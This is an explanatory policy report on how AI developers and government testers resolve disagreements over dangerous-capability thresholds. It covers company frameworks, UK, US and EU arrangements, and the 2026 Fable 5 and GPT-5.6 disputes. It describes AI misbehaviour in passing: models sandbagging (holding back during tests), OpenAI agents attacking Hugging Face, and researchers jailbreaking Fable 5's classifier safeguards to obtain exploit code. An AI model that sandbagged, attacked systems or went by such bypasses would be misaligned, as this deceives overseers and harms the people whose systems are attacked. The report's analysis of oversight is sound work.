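# Resolving disagreements between AI developers and government testers over capability thresholds

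## Capability thresholds and who decides today that one has been crossed

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which new duties begin or some activity has to stop. Large AI developers publish their own thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, often before release. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

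The developer and the institute each end their tests with a finding that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the answer is undetermined. They test the same models in different ways and have different things to lose, so their findings can conflict, and very little law covers such conflicts.

### What the thresholds contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect.

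OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels for each kind of danger. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it could open a new kind of route to such harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, given tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

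Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). A model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

All of these thresholds describe what someone could do with a model in the real world, which no test measures directly. A tester can count how many practice break-ins a model completes, but someone then has to judge what that count implies about real networks and attackers.

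### From a test score to a finding

OpenAI says it runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or attempts by outside experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The scores inform the decision, but OpenAI judges all the evidence together, including how sound the tests were. The panel makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

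OpenAI reached two of the three possible findings about its model Astra within a month. On August 7, 2026, it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, which is an undetermined finding. On September 1, after more evaluations, it reported in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

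Anthropic has moved away from fixed pass marks. Since October 2024 it has asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, and it acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot say in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in use for automating AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

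Applying the current version of that threshold takes subjective judgment. Anthropic will treat it as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also treat it as reached if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain, then a year at double speed brings roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would expect without significant AI help and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Both baselines rest partly on estimates. In July 2026 Anthropic decided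 that a constant overall rate would not count, even if only AI tools kept it from falling, and remarked that the threshold had proven difficult to pin down.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (extra training for the task). Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, in which the model gets many tries and the tester keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but an institute that used both techniques on the same model could well have obtained a higher score.

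OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a finding that a model has crossed a threshold is stronger evidence than a finding that it has not. A model that completes a dangerous task in a sound test has shown that it can, while a model that fails may have had a weak tester or may have held back. OpenAI calls holding back sandbagging, and proposes either elicitation that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

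Safeguards such as refusal training, filters and monitoring limit what users can get from a model without changing what it can do. A tester who works with the public version may therefore measure the model's refusals rather than its capabilities. For this reason, OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and an institute without access to such a version is not running an equivalent test.

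A model changes during training, so a finding about one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in training) may not hold for a later one. OpenAI commits to selecting a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

A finding can then lead to limits on who may use a model or on whether the developer may keep making it more capable through training. OpenAI has applied both. On November 5, 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rates Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI cited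 the possible Critical finding on Astra and a July incident in which its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Two directions of dispute

An institute may find that a model has crossed a threshold while the developer denies it. The developer has an interest in denying it, since accepting the finding can mean delay, costly safeguards or lost customers. But the developer may also be right, for example if the institute's test leaked into the training data or its practice targets were too easy to represent real ones.

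A developer can also declare that a model has crossed a threshold when the institute finds that it has not. The developer may be erring on the side of caution, but the declaration also advertises the model's power and gives a reason to restrict who may use it. Under a company framework today, a finding that a threshold has been crossed triggers the developer's internal duties only if the developer makes or adopts that finding, whatever an institute concludes.

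The developer and the government testers then need a way to manage the disagreement. The developer may accept a hold, a temporary stop or limit on training while the dispute lasts. An interim rule determines whose finding applies in the meantime. The two sides can also arrange a re-test of the same model on terms both accepted beforehand. Those terms may include a guard band, a margin around the threshold within which a result counts as undetermined. Anthropic's first policy had a similar margin, a sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold, but the company dropped it in 2024 because the science could not yet support a precise figure. If the re-test does not settle the matter, a joint panel, chosen by both sides or drawn from a standing list, can rule. Escalation passes the dispute to a higher body, national or international. Little of this existed when two disputes arose in June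 2026, one of them connected to the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5.

### Who has the last word

| Arrangement | Status | Whose finding counts | Can the developer contest it? | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Voluntary company policy | The company's leadership | The finding is its own; outsiders have no right to overturn it | Training and release, by the company's choice |
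| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements, no statutory power | The developer's; AISI advises | There is no binding decision to contest | Training and release, by persuasion only |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Order in force; testing framework unpublished | The NSA director's, for cyber capability only | The order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable right | Early access to models; no power to license training or release |
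| EU AI Act, Articles 92 to 94 | Law in force | The European Commission's | Yes, in a hearing and then before the EU courts | Chiefly the market; its reach into training is doubtful |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on a risk report and any resulting development or release plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by others.

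Anthropic must engage at least one outside reviewer when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that the public could not judge it. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreement. Anthropic wants their judgement to carry weight but makes the decision itself, and it gives government institutes no formal vote. Yet in the same policy, Anthropic writes that one actor's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that third parties should ultimately determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

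OpenAI will work with third-party testers if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group considers their results along with the other evidence, but OpenAI states no rule for what happens when they contradict its own. Google DeepMind also gives the review to internal governance bodies. It aims to inform the authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google decides whether a model meets those conditions.

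The UK institute was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory right to access models. The government said in the paper introducing it that it was not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement, and the memoranda of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are statements of intent without legal force. AISI can test a model before release, and a developer may change a training plan in response to its findings, but a developer that disagrees can proceed anyway. Because AISI issues no binding rulings, developers have nothing to appeal, and disputes over its findings take place in private correspondence or competing publications.

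The main US instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. Section 3(a) requires several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This wording leaves some doubt whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as giving the director the final decision on each model. Section 3(b) supports that reading, since it lets developers ask the government to determine whether a model still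 under development meets the designation. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

A developer has few ways to dispute the designation. The benchmarks are classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Section 5(c) creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer might be able to sue under general administrative law, but American courts usually review an agency's act only if it has legal consequences, and this designation imposes no duty. Breaking Defense (2026) found no way for developers to opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, although giving the government access to a model is voluntary. It is unclear how well the NSA can measure a model that its developer withholds.

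The designation leads to a request for early access. Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners. The period ends at that release, which may come well before the public launch. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models.

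The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final but did not disclose its text, testing metrics or start date. The public therefore does not know whether the framework includes a procedure for resolving disagreements.

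The order does not name CAISI, the Commerce Department centre, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that it also has a part in the framework. Its access to models rests on older voluntary arrangements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has since stopped publishing its research and that its officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. When findings are not published, outsiders cannot easily test them and may not learn that anyone disputes them.

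Of these arrangements, only the European Union's is binding. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that performs a wide range of tasks, if the provider's documents leave its compliance in doubt. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable,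 these enforcement powers were to begin on August 2, 2026.

Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules. The Commission must give its reasons, name the available remedies and hear the provider first, normally allowing at least ten working days. The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. After a formal decision, the provider can bring an action for annulment before the General Court in Luxembourg, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. However, judges would be reviewing a legal concept. The Act has no list of dangerous abilities like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and it presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission could evaluate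 a model and conclude that it poses a systemic risk without considering whether it had crossed its developer's own threshold.

### Whether any text stops a training run

None of these texts imposes a legal duty to halt training because a model has crossed a capability threshold. The strongest commitment is in OpenAI's voluntary framework, in which the company undertakes, for each Critical threshold, to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI makes the finding that triggers the halt and also decides when its safeguards are good enough to end it. In August 2026, before OpenAI had determined whether Astra had crossed a Critical threshold, some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new security rules, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI described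 this as slowing the pace of scaling and announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes a safety review that the company required before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to outside customers.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that with narrower commitments. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly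 consider" a pause. It reasons that pausing alone could give the lead to the least careful developer. Whether it must stop therefore depends on its competitors as well as on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind ties its safety reviews to external launches and, for models that could speed up AI research, to large-scale internal use.

European law comes closest to covering training, but only indirectly. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and the powers listed in Article 93 concern the market. But developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, to show compliance. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to proceed with development only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable. The developer again makes that judgement, though the AI Office can question it.

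California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act could also turn a company's own promise to halt into a legal duty, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face civil penalties. But in May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for that law and the EU code, carrying over what it called the relevant parts of its approach, and Anthropic also handles statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. The state may therefore be unable to enforce a promise to stop training that appears only in a company's main framework.

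## Two disputes of June 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in the release of a new AI model. It issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, and two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had approved. Both disputes concerned release, not training, and the first concerned safeguards rather than capability. Anthropic rated the model underneath Fable 5 as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, but disagreed with the government about whether the filters around that model were good enough for the public to use it.

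### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier blocks a request, an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity.

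According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters story in the Miami Herald, 2026).

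AISI's account was less reassuring. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses), wrote on June 9 that AISI had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that his team got harmful answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row. Anthropic's and AISI's accounts could both be true, since AISI reported only progress towards a universal jailbreak, but they leave very different impressions of how well the safeguards held.

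Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, also found a way past the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the result.

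At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the licence requirement the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

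On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

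### What each side claimed

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not explain how Fable 5 would help them. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave a fuller account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem.

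Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as the flaw. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) called the company's response reckless. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after the dispute, reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named in its test of the exploit code could also reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic called the result a borderline case. It sets its classifiers to block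 some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the bypass had reached only into that margin.

Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and said they involved support for defensive work rather than mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In her own post, she asked the government to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. More than 100 security professionals eventually signed an open letter warning that the controls risked doing more harm than good. The Record reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter.

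The testimony of people who had seen the findings makes it hard to accept the officials' claim, reported by Fox Business, that the bypass had opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. But the government may have been worried about future jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that more serious ones were imminent. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that this bypass gave an attacker little, but not how long the safeguards would have held against better bypasses. AISI's progress suggests that the worry was reasonable. A restriction by nationality was still an odd remedy, since an American attacker could use the same bypass.

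The two sides also disagreed about what happened on the day. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. Both accounts can be true, because a company can refuse to withdraw a model while offering to fix it. A week later, President Trump contradicted his own officials, saying in an interview published on June 19 that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded very quickly (Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026)).

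Earlier disputes made the government's stated reasons harder to trust. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge struck down that label in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Sacks denied any link between that dispute and the export controls, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether they were based on objective security concerns.

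### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a single company to get a licence, effective immediately and without public notice or comment. The legal theory behind this letter was new. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users send it questions and get answers back, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, never leave the servers.

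Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this counts as a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not reveal it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply is that someone could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another. But the regulations exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though a programmer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

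One provision Lutnick cited was also narrower than his order. It covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while his order restricted every foreign national. The second provision he cited covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it.

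Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. He suggested that dangerous answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use regulated items such as cyberattack equipment. In that case, the government could defend a ban on all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, so the legal case would depend on the same factual dispute. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), pointing out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein took this as a sign that they did not already cover it.

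A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day after June 12. Tom Brown, a co-founder, negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which helped reduce friction, according to people interviewed for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

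As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. (CyberScoop gives 99.9 percent, which is more than Anthropic claimed.) But an attacker can try repeatedly. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic had already partly addressed this by saying that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The block rate also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it does not measure how well Fable 5 resists others.

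The new classifier flags harmless requests more often, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints, made days after the model returned, that it was blocking basic biology questions and restricting more coding tasks.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic published no scores or test conditions. If Anthropic's account is correct, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to impose the controls.

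Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made this harder to understand when he testified to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was the part of the department that makes such assessments. Perhaps CAISI considered the safeguards strong and other officials considered them insufficient, but the department did not explain what evaluation it had relied on. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Lutnick described the result as a joint effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a licensing term, and Executive Order 14409 does not authorise licensing.

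Anthropic also promised that when a future model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response and set aside computing power for joint research. It did not say how long the early access would last, or what would happen if the government's testers wanted to stop a release and Anthropic disagreed.

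### The proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a four-criterion scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
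| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on a single prompt, or within a try or two |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. Anthropic published the proposal as a draft on June 30. It included no formula for combining the four scores and no score at which a government should step in.

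The scale would have helped in June by separating how much the Amazon bypass helped an attacker from how likely a worse bypass was, two questions that the public argument mixed up. It deals only with the first. Amazon's bypass would presumably have scored low on capability gain, given the comparison with weaker models. But that comparison depends on which models count as widely available and how hard the testers push them, so a developer that wants a low score has a reason to push the comparison models hard, while an official who wants a high score has a reason to hold back. The draft also does not settle who would do the scoring.

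### GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing to a limited release. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it announced that it would first offer a GPT-5.6 preview only to selected partners that the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz report that the administration had requested this and that OpenAI expected to widen access in the following weeks. OpenAI did not believe that this process should become the "long-term default", but thought that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The public release followed in July.

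Much less is public about this case than about Fable 5. Wingrove and Metz mention no jailbreak, test result or threshold behind the administration's request, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and the government disagreed about the model or only about who should see it first. It is also unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", and the government had just taken a rival's model off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded from the two cases that the voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system in practice, with requirements that nobody, including the administration, knew.

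### What was missing

Lutnick named only a legal provision and a general risk, which left Anthropic without written reasons it could answer. The company said the government had given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him for the factual basis, the tests behind it, the names of those who had prepared them and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard.

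The two sides had no agreed test either. Anthropic measured what the bypass added to existing tools, while the administration worried about what later bypasses might unlock, so a conclusive answer to one question would not have settled the other. They had not decided beforehand how strong Fable 5's safeguards needed to be, so nobody could say whether the model had failed. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the country lacks both a trusted, standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for the problems testers find.

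No neutral tester had a formal role. Amazon, which reported the flaw, invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Anthropic ran the comparison that cleared its own model, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls. AISI was the closest to an outsider and had its own results from before the order, but neither government had given it a role in resolving an American dispute. For GPT-5.6, the administration both requested the limits and approved the customers.

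According to the source close to Anthropic, the company had 90 minutes to withdraw a model that the administration then kept restricted "until further notice". Lutnick had no deadline for reviewing the controls, a gap that proposals for time limits on government holds would close. The executive order's 30-day window would not have helped, since it covers early access to unreleased models. It also leaves open what happens if testers and developers still disagree when it ends, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes.

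Anthropic also had no ready way to appeal the finding itself. It could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had issued the order, and a lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain. It negotiated instead. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick partly relented on June 26 but reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations "at any time". Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit their models if they do not follow the voluntary route.

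## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated over Fable 5 for eighteen days without publishing an agreed account of what they disagreed about. Before anyone runs another test in a dispute over a capability threshold, the two technical teams should write a joint statement of what each side tested, how it tested, what it found and how it interprets the threshold. The American, British and European arrangements do not require such a statement.

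The statement should also name the duty that depends on the finding. Anthropic sometimes goes into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it has already put in place the protections that crossing it would require. A developer and a tester in that position may decide they have nothing worth disputing.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability at 50 percent success on 100 test tasks. The developer reports 41 successes and concludes that its model has not crossed the threshold, while a government institute reports 62 and concludes that it has. Each possible cause of such a gap has already complicated the testing of a real model.

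The teams can first check whether chance could explain the gap, because this needs only the two scores. A model with a fixed probability of success on each task will not get the same score every time. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is 4.9 percentage points for each side. The standard error of the gap between them is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 6.9 points, so the 21-point gap is about three standard errors. If both sides had measured the same underlying success rate, a gap at least that large would appear in about three of every thousand pairs of tests.

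This calculation assumes that each side drew its own tasks from a common pool. If both used the same 100 tasks, chance is even less likely to explain the gap between their results, because differences in task difficulty no longer add to the variation. Chance is a more plausible explanation when tasks are related. If 20 of the 100 depend on the same piece of software, the model will tend to pass or fail them together, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

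Chance matters more when each score is compared with the threshold of 50. The developer's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 51, so its own test does not quite rule out that the model is at the threshold. The institute's interval, from about 52 to 72, is entirely above the threshold.

### Which model each side tested

Two teams can test different models under the same name, so the joint statement should identify the exact checkpoint each side used and the safeguards that were active. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

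Anthropic ran its chemical and biological tests on several versions of Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5. The outside experts and trial participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version with its safeguards removed, while the automated tests for novel weapons ran on the final model. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar abilities but did not compare them directly. If an institute tested only the final model and disagreed with Anthropic's experts, neither side would know how much of the disagreement came from testing different versions.

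Refusals can also distort scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, on a test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time, against 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.2 Thinking's apparently lower score to this. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they do not hide an ability. In the invented example, if nine of the developer's 59 failures were refusals, counting them as successes would raise its score from 41 to 50 and put the model at the threshold.

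Each side can check for this kind of difference by counting the model's refusals in its own tests and then running the same few dozen tasks on both copies of the model.

### How hard each side tried

Elicitation can change a score more than a new generation of model does. Stein-Perlman (2025), *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also reports that outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5 percent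 to 100 percent.

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to overlook. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

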